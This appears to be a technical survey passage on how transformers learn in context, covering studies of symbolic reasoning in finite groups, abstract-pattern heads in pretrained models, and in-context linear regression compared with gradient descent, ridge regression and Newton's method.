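In off-by-one addition, the prompt changes the rule but 3 still means three, so a model can store a periodic code for each number in its embedding and use it in every prompt. A stored code would be useless if the symbols changed meaning from prompt to prompt. Researchers have used finite groups, a basic algebraic structure, to study what a transformer learns in that case.

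### A group with three elements

A group is a set of elements with an operation that combines any two of them into an element of the same set. The numbers 0, 1 and 2 form a group under addition modulo 3, where 1 + 2 gives 0 and 2 + 2 gives 1. Write k for 0, m for 1 and t for 2, and write "mt" for m combined with t. The full table is then:

| | k | m | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| k | k | m | t |
| m | m | t | k |
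| t | t | k | m |

Every group obeys a few rules:

- closure: combining two elements never leads outside the set;
- identity: one element, here k, leaves all the others unchanged, so km = m;
- inverses: each element has a partner that takes it back to the identity, as in mt = k;
- associativity: (xy)z always equals x(yz).

These rules imply that if y and z differ, then xy and xz differ too (the cancellation law). So no element can appear twice in the same row or column of the table. In this group xy also equals yx, but that isn't true of all groups. For example, turning a triangle and then flipping it gives a different result from flipping it and then turning it.

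### New meanings in every sequence

Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (*In-Context Algebra*, 2025) trained small transformers on sequences of up to 200 facts such as "mm=t, kt=t, tm=k". For each sequence, they chose one or more groups and randomly assigned 16 letters to the elements, with no letter shared between groups. The letter m might be the identity in one sequence and a reflection of a pentagon in the next, so the model can learn what m stands for only from how m combines with other letters.

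The main model had four layers with eight attention heads each. The training groups were addition modulo each number from 3 to 10 and the symmetries of the triangle, square and pentagon, which have 6, 8 and 10 elements. In the symmetry groups, swapping the two letters can change the result.

A model could answer about 45% of these queries after 50 facts, and about 90% after 200, just by copying an earlier answer. Todd and colleagues therefore also tested queries "xy=" in sequences that contained neither xy nor yx. Accuracy on these stayed low early in training, then rose abruptly and became nearly perfect. The model needed more facts for larger groups.

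They also tested structures that the model had never seen, again without allowing copying:

| Structure | Rules it must obey | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Three other groups with eight elements | all the group rules | nearly perfect |
| Semigroups | closure and associativity | nearly perfect with enough facts |
| Quasigroups | closure and cancellation | at most 50% |
| Magmas | closure only | near zero |

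The failure on magmas is expected, because their tables can be arbitrary and the missing entries can't be inferred from the known ones. Random guessing should still score slightly above zero, so the model may be ruling out correct answers by applying a cancellation law that doesn't hold for magmas. Quasigroups do obey that law, and when it left only one possible answer, accuracy reached 100% at around 50 facts. It is less clear why the model does so well on semigroups, since associativity is the rule it handles worst.

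### Five strategies

Todd and colleagues proposed five strategies that could answer a query. To test each one, they built sequences that contained the facts it needs and left out any that would allow an easier form of copying. Here are the strategies in the three-element group, with the model's accuracy on sequences of 50 facts:

| Strategy | Known facts | Query | Reasoning | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
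| Verbatim copying | mt=k | mt= | the same query had the answer k | 100% |
| Commutative copying | tm=k | mt= | the reversed query had the answer k | 98% |
| Identity recognition | kt=t | km= | k changes nothing, so the answer is m | 99% |
| Closure and cancellation | mk=m, mm=t | mt= | the answer is k, m or t, and m already gives m and t with other letters | 97% |
| Associative composition | mm=t, tm=k, km=m | tt= | tt = t(mm) = (tm)m = km = m | 60% |

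Associative composition is the only strategy that requires chaining several facts. Accuracy on it never exceeded 66% and fell to 40% with 200 facts. Some correct answers may also be lucky guesses among a few remaining letters.

A model can do well on the overall task without this skill. Todd and colleagues varied the size of the network and found that a four-layer and an eight-layer model both scored 99.4% on queries that rule out copying. But on associative sequences, the four-layer model scored 85.9% and the eight-layer model 51.6%.

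To find out how much the strategies could explain, the researchers wrote each one as a short program and applied the programs in a fixed order. Each program got credit only for queries that the earlier ones could not solve. These are the shares, averaged over sequences of different lengths:

| | Ordinary sequences | No copying possible |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copying | 67.9% | – |
| Commutative copying | 12.1% | – |
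| Identity recognition | 4.2% | 28.7% |
| Closure and cancellation | 2.7% | 39.1% |
| Associative composition | 3.6% | 16.9% |
| All strategies together | 90.4% | 84.7% |
| The model's accuracy | 92.4% | 87.3% |

Copying could answer 80% of ordinary queries, so a test on ordinary sequences would reveal little about the other strategies. The strategies and the model appear to differ by only 2.0 and 2.6 points. The gap is probably larger in the sequences without copying, because the total gives full credit for associative composition, which the model often gets wrong. Guessing could account for part of the gap. For instance, if cancellation leaves two letters, a guess is right half the time.

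### Copying, promoting and suppressing letters

The table lists strategies that could produce the right answers. To find out how the model actually produces them, Todd and colleagues took each head's output at the final "=" of a sequence where copying works and patched it into a sequence where copying is impossible. One head in the last layer raised the probability of the copied answer by 0.91 on average, and no other head raised it by more than 0.08. It was also the only head with a strong effect on commutative copying, an effect of 0.48.

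This copying head works like an induction head, except that it matches a pair of letters instead of one token. If the exact pair has appeared before, the head attends to that pair's answer. If only the reversed pair has appeared, it attends to the reversed pair's answer. In the symmetry groups that answer is often different, but the head copies it anyway. In these cases, the token it promoted most was the one it attended to most 97% of the time, but was the correct answer only 32.5% of the time. When the researchers inserted a false fact with the same pair, the head promoted both the false answer and the true one. Other components must therefore correct it when the order of the letters matters.

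For a query such as "km=", where k is the identity, another head in the last layer promotes both k and m. The copying head attends to earlier facts that reveal the identity and suppresses k, which leaves m as the answer. Because the copying head promotes a letter in some contexts and suppresses one in others, knowing which head is active isn't enough to tell which strategy the model is using.

The last attention layer's output also contains a direction that separates identity queries from all others. The researchers tested it on 5,000 queries that did not involve the identity:

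- When they pushed the activation towards the identity side, the model answered with one of the two query letters 99.2% of the time, but gave both nearly equal scores.
- When they also inserted a false fact that made the left letter look like the identity, the model chose the right letter 96.1% of the time. With the roles reversed, it chose the left letter 79.6% of the time.
- The false fact alone usually misled the model. Pushing the activation away from the identity side restored the correct answer in 97.0% of cases.

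To apply the cancellation law, the model promotes every letter in the same group and suppresses those that the law rules out. For "mt=", one head attends mostly to the answers of earlier facts with m on the left, and another to the answers of earlier facts with t on the right. Both heads lower the scores of the letters they attend to.

Todd and colleagues looked for two sets of directions in the last attention layer's output, one for the group's members and one for the excluded letters. They trained each set so that swapping it between two sequences would produce a predictable answer. If one sequence supplies the members a, b and c, and the other excludes b and c, the model should answer a. With 16 directions for the group's members, this worked 99.8% of the time. The same search failed at most other places in the network, which makes it less likely that it succeeded here only because it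 was optimised for the expected answer. The directions for excluded letters worked almost as reliably when the sequences contained no identity queries. With identity queries included, success levelled off at about 75%, which is more evidence that the model handles them separately.

### The order in which the skills appear

The skills appeared in much the same order in every training run:

1. The model learns where "=" and the commas go.
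2. It learns which letters belong to the same group, and begins to promote both letters of the query. This already gives about 50% accuracy on identity queries.
3. It learns verbatim copying, then commutative copying.
4. It gradually improves at identity recognition and cancellation together.
5. It begins to solve some associative sequences.

Todd and colleagues suggest that identity recognition and cancellation improve together because both require suppressing letters. The model learns group membership early because it has to predict the second letter of a fact after seeing the first, and any letter from the same group is possible.

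When their training sequences mixed several groups, models also learned sooner to answer queries that copying can't answer, although their training loss was higher. Such sequences contain fewer repeated facts, so copying works less often and training favors other methods more.

### Variables that stand for numbers

Networks find quite different solutions when every symbol keeps the same meaning. For example, Nanda and colleagues' network used points on circles to solve the same kind of problem as addition modulo 3 to 10.

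*Grokking Finite-Dimensional Algebra* (2026) summarises earlier work on finite groups, in which networks recovered the group's representation. A representation writes each element as a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined element. For modular addition these matrices can be rotations, which correspond to the circles described earlier. Researchers disagree about other groups. *Can small transformers learn the language of Coxeter groups?* (2026) recounts that one team attributed a network's success to representations, while another reinterpreted it in terms of quotient groups, which are smaller groups formed by treating several elements as one.

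A task with both fixed and changing symbols comes from Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*. Their prompts amount to "c=1, b=17, a=42, b+19=", with addition modulo 59, so the answer here is 36. The letters get new values in every prompt, but the numbers always mean the same thing. The model was a transformer with two layers, one head per layer and a single MLP layer at the end. It works as follows:

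1. In the first layer, the position of 17 attends to the letter before it and records that 17 belongs to b. The final "=" attends to the two things to be added, b and 19.
2. In the second layer, the "=" matches its record of b with the one at 17, and retrieves 17. It also retrieves 19 directly.
3. The MLP layer adds the two numbers, using Fourier features.

The lookup is a modified induction circuit that passes a number to the MLP instead of predicting it as the next token. Exoo and colleagues found that the vector entering the MLP was nearly the same for "b+19" with b=17 as for "17+19". When they skipped the lookup and gave the two numbers to the addition part, it added 99.94% of all pairs correctly. The same component therefore does the addition whether a number appears directly or through a letter.

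The model learned to add plain numbers in roughly the first 5,000 training steps, and the lookup emerged abruptly soon afterwards. For a simplified version of the model, Exoo and colleagues proved that once the model can add, a training step on prompts with one letter pushes the second layer towards the right lookup. The trained model scored 99.4% on pairs of numbers that it had never had to add in training, either directly or through letters.

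The two studies suggest that models tend to learn geometric solutions when symbols have fixed meanings and symbolic solutions when the meanings change. Exoo and colleagues' model fits this pattern, using attention to look up the letters and circles to add the numbers. But the studies also differ in group size. The largest training group in *In-Context Algebra* has 10 elements, so cancellation has to exclude at most nine letters. With 59 elements it would have to exclude 58, which would take far more facts. A cleaner test would train the same network on the same group twice, once with fixed symbols and once with symbols reassigned in every sequence.

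The arrow prompt is closer to *Assign and Add*, because 2, 5 and 4 keep their usual meanings and only the rule comes from the prompt.

### Abstract patterns in pretrained models

Pretrained models can also follow rules over arbitrary symbols. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) tests them on abstract patterns such as ABA, where a model should complete "lamp frog lamp, seven door seven, green chair" with "green". In ABB patterns the second word repeats, so the answer would be "chair". The model only has to choose between the two words in the unfinished example, so the task involves no algebra. The nearest equivalent in the group task is identity recognition, where the answer is also one of the two letters in the query.

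Ordinary induction can't complete the pattern, because neither "green" nor "chair" has appeared before. Yang and colleagues propose a circuit with three stages:

1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the words within each example. At the second "lamp", they attend to the first one and record its place in the example instead of the word itself.
2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads attend from the end of the prompt to these records, and predict that the next word will again repeat the one in first place.
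3. In later layers, retrieval heads attend to the first word of the unfinished example and copy "green".

To separate these stages, the researchers patched activations between prompts such as "lamp frog lamp" and "frog lamp lamp". Both end in "lamp", which repeats the first word in one prompt and the second in the other. Patching a head that carries the pattern should therefore change the answer, while patching one that carries only the word should not. To find the retrieval heads, they kept the pattern and swapped the two words of the unfinished example.

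Llama-3.1 with 70 billion parameters got 95% of these prompts right when given two examples, and the effects appeared at the expected positions and in the expected order of layers. Ablating the highest-scoring heads of any one type quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to near zero. Yang and colleagues found similar evidence across three tasks in the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families, but the results for GPT-2 were less clear. The heads' outputs also retained some information about the particular words, so the symbols are only approximately abstract.

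The symbolic induction heads seem to be different from the ordinary induction heads. Across all heads in the 70-billion-parameter model, Yang and colleagues found that the symbolic induction score had a correlation of only 0.13 with the ordinary induction score, but 0.82 with the function vector score. We would expect some of this difference, because only the function vector score was based on the same ABA and ABB prompts as the symbolic induction score. Still, the low correlation with ordinary induction fits Yin and Steinhardt's finding that learning from examples depends mainly on heads other than induction heads.

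Many algebraic rewritings can be treated as patterns of this kind, such as turning log(xy) into log(x) + log(y) for new values of x and y. In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024), Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues designed a transformer by hand that infers such a template from one example and fills it with new symbols. Its attention differs slightly from the standard kind. Their design shows that this sort of architecture can process symbols, but trained models may do it differently.

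### More examples strengthen the same heads

The 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 needs more examples than the large Llama model. Gemma-2's accuracy on ABA prompts rises from 17% with one example to 93% with four and 99% with ten. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) examines whether the extra examples cause the model to use additional attention heads or strengthen the ones it already uses.

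Adding examples to the prompt mostly strengthens the same heads. The effect of individual heads grew up to eightfold between one example and ten, while the most important symbolic induction and retrieval heads stayed largely the same. Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters showed a similar pattern. The ranking was less stable in Qwen3-4B, where only one of the top five symbolic induction heads stayed in the top five throughout. Examples in the prompt don't change a model's weights, so any circuit it uses must in some sense exist beforehand. It is more informative that mostly the same heads matter at each number of examples.

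Wessel then copied the outputs of these heads from prompts with ten examples into prompts with fewer. With one example, accuracy on ABA rose from 17% to 88%. With no examples, when the model saw only the two words of the query, accuracy rose from 1% to 56%. Given the same query, the model produced the first word or the second depending on which pattern the copied activations came from.

But both prompts contained the same query words, so the retrieval heads could have carried the answer itself. To rule this out, a control experiment patched only the symbolic induction heads, using activations from a prompt with entirely different words. In Llama-3.1, this raised accuracy on prompts without examples from 2.5% to 38.5%, as much as patching from a prompt with the same words. In Gemma-2, it raised accuracy to 23%, compared with 31% for the same words. The symbolic induction heads therefore carry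 the pattern in a form that transfers to new words, completely in Llama-3.1 and partly in Gemma-2.

A function vector can replace much of this signal. Wessel built one for each pattern from 29 heads in Gemma-2 and added it to prompts without examples, then repeated the test with some of the heads disabled:

| Intervention | ABA | ABB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 11% |
| Function vector | 86% | 88.5% |
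| Function vector, symbolic induction heads disabled | 65% | 89% |
| Function vector, retrieval heads disabled | 13% | 28.5% |

The vector can largely replace the symbolic induction heads, but the model still needs its retrieval heads to turn the pattern into a word. The vector had to be 25 times its normal size to work this well. At normal size, it raised accuracy on ABA only to 2%, so the experiment is better evidence of what the retrieval heads can respond to than of what they usually receive.

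Wessel tested Gemma-2 on letter strings such as "a b c → a b d, d e f →", where the model has to replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet instead of copying it. The symbolic induction head and the retrieval head that mattered most were the same as for ABA and ABB, but the leading abstraction heads were different.

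## Learning numerical functions from input-output pairs

The add-k task is the simplest case of in-context regression. The prompt gives pairs (x, f(x)) from an unknown function f, followed by a new x, and the model has to predict f(x). For example, if f multiplies its input by a constant, the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 6) imply that f(4) is 12. Statisticians often know the best possible prediction for a regression problem, so researchers can compare a transformer's answers with those of textbook algorithms.

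Most of this work uses a small transformer trained only on regression prompts, with no text. Each prompt usually has a new function, so memorising earlier functions doesn't help. Each input is typically a list of numbers, which enters the network as a vector, and the network outputs a number directly. It doesn't need digit tokens or periodic codes, so its task is quite different from the arrow prompt in a language model.

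### From linear functions to decision trees

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained transformers from scratch on four families of functions. They compared each with methods designed for that family:

| Family of functions | Methods for comparison |
|---|---|
| Linear functions | Least squares |
| Sparse linear functions, where most inputs have no effect | Lasso, which favours solutions with few non-zero weights |
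| Decision trees | Greedy tree-building and boosted trees |
| Two-layer neural networks | A network of the same kind, trained on the examples |

The transformers roughly matched the specialised methods on three of the families and did better on decision trees. The linear functions took 20 inputs and had the form f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w₂₀x₂₀. Without noise, 20 examples are generally just enough to determine the 20 weights.

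Garg and colleagues tested whether a transformer does well by finding earlier inputs that resemble the query and blending their answers. They gave every example input in a prompt the same pattern of positive and negative numbers, but let the query have any pattern. Each input had 20 numbers, so the query shared the examples' pattern only about once in a million prompts and was rarely close to any of them. The transformer's error barely changed, which is evidence against blending. But the experiment measured only the transformer's predictions, which many algorithms could produce.

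### One attention layer as a step of gradient descent

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proposed a specific algorithm. Gradient descent is the procedure behind the training of most neural networks, which repeatedly adjusts weights to reduce an error. In their account, the transformer's own weights stay fixed while it reads the prompt. It adjusts the weights of a small linear model that exists only in its activations.

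Suppose the small model predicts wx from a single input x. Its error on the examples is

L(w) = ½ Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)²

and a step of gradient descent with step size η changes w to

w_new = w − η Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ

Starting from w = 0, the new weight is η Σ yᵢxᵢ. For a query q, the small model then predicts

w_new × q = η Σ yᵢ(xᵢq)

An attention layer can compute the right-hand side. It multiplies the query q by each key xᵢ to decide how much to read from example i, and what it reads is the value yᵢ. With the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 6), the query 4 and a step size of 1/5, the products are 1 × 4 = 4 and 2 × 4 = 8, and the layer returns

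(3 × 4 + 6 × 8) / 5 = 12

This requires linear attention, which leaves out the softmax that makes a standard head's weights positive and sum to one. A standard head that copies by similarity returns a weighted average of the earlier answers, so it can't return more than 6, however much weight it puts on the second example. The linear layer weights the two answers by 0.8 and 1.6, which add up to 2.4, so its output can exceed 6.

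The step reaches exactly 12 only because 1/5 is the ideal step size for these inputs, whose squares add up to 5. Given (1, 3) and (3, 9), the same layer would answer 24. A trained layer has to use the step size that works best on average, and further layers can reduce the remaining error. In the construction by von Oswald and colleagues, each layer also replaces the examples' answers with the small model's remaining errors on them. With a step size of 1/10, the first layer predicts 6 and leaves errors of 1.5 and 3 on the examples. The second adds (1.5 × 4 + 3 × 8)/10 = 3, bringing the prediction to 9, and a third would bring it to 10.5.

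This shows only that suitable weights exist. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that, for one layer of linear attention on randomly generated linear problems, the weights with the lowest possible loss implement one step of gradient descent.

Training also produces this solution. Von Oswald and colleagues trained single linear layers on problems with ten inputs and ten examples. After a simple rescaling, the trained weight matrices matched the constructed ones, and averaging the two sets of weights left the loss unchanged. When the test inputs were larger than those in training, the layer's error grew in the same way as gradient descent's. This evidence from the weights applies only to this architecture.

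The match with gradient descent is looser in networks closer to a real transformer. Linear networks with several layers did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. Their predictions closely followed a variant that von Oswald and colleagues call GD++, which also transforms the inputs at each step to correct for the error changing more steeply in some directions than in others. However, in a network with five layers with separate weights, averaging the trained and constructed weights raised the loss. Agreement was also worse with softmax attention.

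Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, studied networks that reuse the same weights in every layer. In such a network with two layers and two inputs, the best weights also rotate the direction of each step when the prompt has at least 15 examples. The optimal method can therefore depend on prompt length, even for a linear network.

Linear fitting can also produce curves if an MLP layer transforms the inputs first. Von Oswald and colleagues trained such a network to fit sine waves from ten points, and it behaved much like a network whose last layer takes one step of gradient descent. *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?* (2023) gives constructions for transformers that also transform the input and then learn a linear function of the result, and reports that trained transformers contain several of the constructions' high-level mechanisms.

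### Where copying comes in

The construction assumes that each position holds both x and y, but an ordinary prompt puts them at separate positions. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore trained a network with two attention layers on prompts that alternate between inputs and answers. The network's performance matched that of one step of gradient descent, not two. Just before its performance jumped to that level, the first layer's output at each position became sensitive to the neighbouring token but not to the others.

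They concluded that the first layer copies x and y into one place and the second fits the function. The first layer resembles the previous-token head in an induction circuit, so a model could use this half of the circuit both to continue patterns and to fit functions, with different later heads for each. The evidence is preliminary, as the researchers say, because it comes from the network's sensitivity during training and not from disabling the copying.

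### Least squares, ridge regression and Newton's method

For a single input, least squares has a short formula:

w = Σ xᵢyᵢ / Σ xᵢ² = (3 + 12) / (1 + 4) = 3

Ridge regression adds a constant λ to the denominator, which pulls the weight towards zero. With λ = 1, the weight is 15/6 = 2.5 and the prediction for 4 is 10. This prediction is less accurate if the examples are exact, but likely to be closer if they are noisy and large weights are rare. When the noise and the weights both follow normal distributions centred on zero, the best λ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the weights.

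*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) compared trained transformers with these methods. A 16-layer model closely matched least squares on noiseless problems with eight input variables. With fewer than eight examples, many sets of weights fit perfectly, and the model's predictions matched those of the set with the smallest norm, which least squares picks by convention. When the researchers added noise, the predictions were closest to ridge regression with the best λ. Tests with few examples or added noise help tell the methods apart, because any sound method gives the same answer when there are plenty of exact examples.

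The best-fitting method depended on the model's depth. One-layer models best matched a single step of gradient descent, though not closely. Models with two to four layers best matched ridge regression, and those with eight or more best matched least squares. Akyürek and colleagues had also proved that a transformer can implement gradient descent or update a ridge solution one example at a time, but these proofs don't establish which method a trained model uses.

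Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argue that gradient descent is too slow to explain deep models. They point instead to the iterative Newton method, which improves an estimate m of 1/Σxᵢ². For the two example pairs, Σxᵢ² is 5 and each round computes

m_new = 2m − 5m²

The prediction for 4 is then 15 × 4 × m, or 60m. If m starts at 0.1, Newton's first prediction is 6, the same as after one gradient step of size 1/10. From there the two methods separate:

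| Further rounds | Gradient descent | Iterative Newton |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 10.5 | 11.25 |
| 3 | 11.25 | 11.95 |

Each round of Newton's method squares the remaining relative error, while each gradient step here halves it. After three rounds, Newton's method reaches the same error as gradient descent does after eight steps. With several inputs, m becomes a matrix, but the advantage is similar.

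Fu and colleagues trained a separate output stage for each layer of a 12-layer transformer to see how its prediction develops, using problems with 20 inputs and up to 40 examples. From about layer 3 to layer 9, each layer made as much progress as roughly three iterations of Newton's method. The number of gradient descent steps needed to match a layer's prediction grew exponentially with depth, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps.

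Gradient descent slowed badly when the inputs varied much more in some directions than in others, needing about 2,000 steps. The transformer still matched Newton's method after 21 rounds, as it had on the easier data. A fixed correction to the inputs couldn't explain the transformer's result, because the directions changed from prompt to prompt.

Fu and colleagues proved that a transformer with k + 8 layers can run k rounds of Newton's method. Their trained models can't be using exactly that construction, because it completes one round per layer and the trained layers progress about three times as fast. The proof also uses a different kind of attention from the trained models. The layers' progress also resembled that of BFGS, a related method, so Fu and colleagues claim only that the model uses some second-order method, one that uses the error's curvature as well as its slope.

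This narrows the disagreement with von Oswald and colleagues, whose GD++ also corrects for curvature. Fu and colleagues mention later work in which a variant of gradient descent converged as fast as Newton's method. Plain gradient descent does not explain the deep models well, but several faster methods still could, and they may not differ much from one another.

Matching predictions don't show which quantities the model computes, so Akyürek and colleagues used probes to look for two candidates, the sums Σ xᵢyᵢ and the least-squares weights, on problems with four inputs. The sums became readable around layer 7 and the weights around layer 12, which is the order needed to calculate the weights from the sums. Probes did worse on a control model that had learned one fixed function and so didn't have to infer one from examples.

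However, non-linear probes recovered both quantities better than linear ones, so the model doesn't store them in the simple form the constructions assume. Since a probe can do some of the calculation itself, a stronger test would be to replace the encoded weights with those of another function and check whether the predictions change to match.

### What softmax attention does with two heads

Real language models use softmax attention, which can't apply weights of 0.8 and 1.6 within one head. He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, found that trained models get round this by subtracting one head from another. They studied a single attention layer, mostly with five inputs and 40 noisy examples. Whatever the number of heads, the trained layer came close to

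prediction = Σₕ μₕ × (average of the yᵢ, weighted by exp(ωₕ xᵢ·q))

where xᵢ·q measures the similarity between an example's input and the query, and each head h has just two important numbers. ωₕ sets how sharply the head favours similar inputs, and μₕ multiplies the result. Each head alone is a kernel regressor, a method that predicts a weighted average of nearby answers.

A layer with one head can only rescale such an average. With two heads, the layer learned a positive head that gives more weight to inputs similar to the query and a negative head that gives more weight to dissimilar ones, and it subtracted the negative head's output from the positive head's. Their ω values were about 0.13 and −0.13.

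The same values show the effect on the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 6). For the query 4, the positive head's average is 4.88 and the negative head's is 4.12. Both lie between 3 and 6, but multiplying their difference of 0.76 by about 15.7 gives the correct answer, 12. The same multiplier gives 22.5 for the query 8, fairly close to the correct 24. The difference between the two similarity-weighted averages is nearly linear in the query, so scaling it can produce answers well beyond those in the prompt.

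When ω is small, this difference approximates a step of gradient descent on inputs from which the layer has subtracted their average, which He and colleagues call debiased gradient descent. Two heads had a lower error than one, and adding more made almost no difference. The error was close to that of a single gradient step and stayed within a roughly constant factor of the lowest possible error.

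Softmax attention also handles prompts of a new length better than linear attention does. If a prompt lists (1, 3) and (2, 6) twice, the linear layer with its fixed step size of 1/5 doubles its answer to 24, because every term appears twice in the sum. A softmax head takes an average, which the repetition doesn't change. He et al. found that their softmax models kept improving on prompts longer than those in training.

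These results weaken the distinction between copying and fitting. A head that averages answers, weighted by similarity, does a soft version of what an induction head does, and two such heads can together approximate a regression algorithm. But the study covers only one layer without MLPs and does not explain how the 12-layer models make such rapid progress.

### Recalling a known function or fitting a new one

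All of these models were trained on an effectively unlimited supply of functions. A model trained on only a few functions can memorize them and use the prompt to pick among them.

Suppose a model was trained only on f(x) = 2x and f(x) = 5x, and its prompt contains the examples (1, 3) and (2, 6). Neither function fits, but 2x comes much closer, so a model that uses only its training functions predicts about 8 for the query 4. Ridge regression with λ = 0.25 predicts 11.4.

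Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, varied the number of training functions to find out when a transformer relies on those functions and when it uses a more general method. Each function took eight input numbers, and each prompt gave up to 16 noisy examples. For each model, they calculated the ideal predictor for each case. The first averages the training functions, weighted by how well each explains the examples. The second is ridge regression, which is best when any function might occur.

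With up to about 64 training functions, the transformer behaved like the predictor that recalls functions and did badly on new ones. With more functions, it moved towards ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues located a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 functions by increasing the amount of training data per function. The extra data made the model more like the recalling predictor below the threshold and more like ridge regression above it.

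The result above the threshold is surprising because the list of functions is still finite, and recalling them would still give the lowest training loss. The model instead learned a general method that did slightly worse on its training task. The threshold fell with stronger weight decay, which penalises large weights, and rose with network size. For a smaller transformer, it was about 2,900 functions.

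The distinction also matters for add-k. The experiments used only 30 values of k, so a language model could succeed by recognising one of a small set of familiar rules, and accuracy alone would not distinguish this from estimating k as a number.

### Training on copying and training on regression

*Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (Geerts, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares what the same small architecture, with two attention layers and no MLPs, learns from two kinds of training.

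For the first kind, each prompt used seven images with a hidden ranking. It showed every pair of images adjacent in the ranking, once in each order, with a label for which image ranked higher. The query repeated one of these pairs, so the network could answer by copying the earlier label. The network developed previous-token heads in the first layer and induction heads in the second, and the induction heads appeared just as its loss fell sharply.

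Ablating any one second-layer head usually made little difference, but ablating one particular head, which had a low induction score, greatly reduced performance. When Geerts and colleagues kept only that head and one other, performance rose with the other head's induction score. The induction heads therefore contributed to performance, but they also depended on a head that induction scores alone would not identify.

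In the second kind of training, the prompts contained 12 noisy input-output pairs from a random linear function. The resulting network showed no clear previous-token or induction heads, and its attention was spread over many positions.

The two networks also behaved differently on the image-ordering task. The prompt shows that A ranks above B and B above C, but never shows A and C together, so the network must infer that A ranks above C. The network trained on copying failed at such comparisons unless they involved the first or last image in the order. The one trained on regression could make them without further training. Geerts and colleagues attribute this to linear regression giving each item a score, which puts all the items in order.

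This is the most direct evidence that copying and regression can lead to different mechanisms in the same architecture. We should expect this difference, because the random inputs in regression prompts almost never repeat, so a head that relies on exact matches has nothing to match.

The missing previous-token heads are harder to explain, because a network that receives x and y at separate positions still has to pair them. Von Oswald and colleagues saw signs of a copying layer in a similar setup. The pairing might be spread over several heads that don't individually look like previous-token heads. The evidence for the regression network comes from its attention patterns, which can't rule this out. Disabling attention between each input and its answer would test this better.

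### Numbers given to a language model as text

Pretrained language models can also fit numerical functions without being trained for it directly. In *From Words to Numbers* (2024), Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues gave models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 input-output pairs written as text. On Friedman #2, a standard non-linear test problem, Claude 3 outperformed several methods designed for regression, including random forests, gradient boosting and nearest neighbours. As the number of examples grew, the gap between the models' average error and that of the best fixed predictor shrank.

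These models learned something useful from the numbers, but their scores don't show how. A language model might fit a function, recognise a familiar one, or interpolate between similar examples. The most capable models in the study are also closed, so outside researchers can't patch or ablate them.

Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi tried to separate learning from recall in *Learning vs Retrieval* (2024). They gave models real regression problems and varied the information in the prompt. When a prompt names the variables, a model can use what it learned in training about how they relate. Without the names, it has to rely more on the examples. They concluded that models both learn from the examples and recall prior knowledge, in proportions that depend on that knowledge and on how much information the examples contain. Raventós and colleagues found a similar contrast, but in this study a change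 to the prompt can shift the balance within a single trained model.

It is more doubtful that pretrained models use gradient descent internally. Dai and colleagues argued in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* that few-shot prompting changes a language model much as fine-tuning on the examples does. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi disputed this in *Do Pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023). They pointed out that earlier experiments used models trained specifically for in-context learning, and that the hand-built weights in the proofs have properties that the weights of real language models lack.

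They also found that prompting and gradient descent changed LLaMA-7B's outputs differently, and that the order of the examples affected the two processes differently. A gradient step on all the examples at once doesn't depend on their order, since 3 × 4 + 6 × 8 equals 6 × 8 + 3 × 4, but a language model's answers often depend on the order of the examples in its prompt.

The objection is strongest against the claim that a prompt has the same effect as fine-tuning the language model itself. It is weaker against von Oswald and colleagues' proposal, in which the language model adjusts a small internal model and could process the examples one at a time. But that proposal also lacks comparable evidence from the weights of a pretrained language model.

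The most detailed view inside such a model comes from add-k. If the differences yᵢ − xᵢ are noisy measurements of k, the least-squares estimate of k is their average. The attention heads that Hu and colleagues found in Llama do something similar when they combine the examples' signals for k, so one could describe them as doing a regression for this simple function.

The periodic code makes that description less convincing. In "2→5, 7→12, 4→", the differences are 3 and 5, so least squares would estimate k as 4 and answer 8. If a head blends the codes for 3 and 5 equally, the blend's period-10 circle points to 4, but its period-2 feature still indicates an odd number, because 3 and 5 are both odd. Blending periodic codes works well when every example shares the same k, as in the experiments, but can give contradictory signals when the examples are noisy. A model that fits noisy data well would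 need another way to represent its estimate, perhaps the roughly linear code for size that language models also have. An easy first test would be to give Llama prompts like this one and check whether it favours 8 or the odd-difference answers 7 and 9.

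## Tests of whether arithmetic shares components with other tasks

Much of the evidence for sharing so far is indirect, such as similar codes for numbers or important heads in neighbouring layers. A more direct approach is to find a circuit for each of two tasks and compare the circuits. Researchers compare them by overlap of connections and by cross-task faithfulness, and these two measures often give conflicting results.

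### Overlap and transfer

Suppose two tasks each have a circuit of 100 connections, or edges, and 20 of these edges are the same. The circuits then contain 180 different edges, so their overlap is 20/180, or 0.11. This is well above chance, since two random sets of 100 edges from a model with 4,000 would share only two or three. The measure counts every edge equally, so if the 20 shared edges account for most of the model's performance on both tasks, it understates how similar the mechanisms are.

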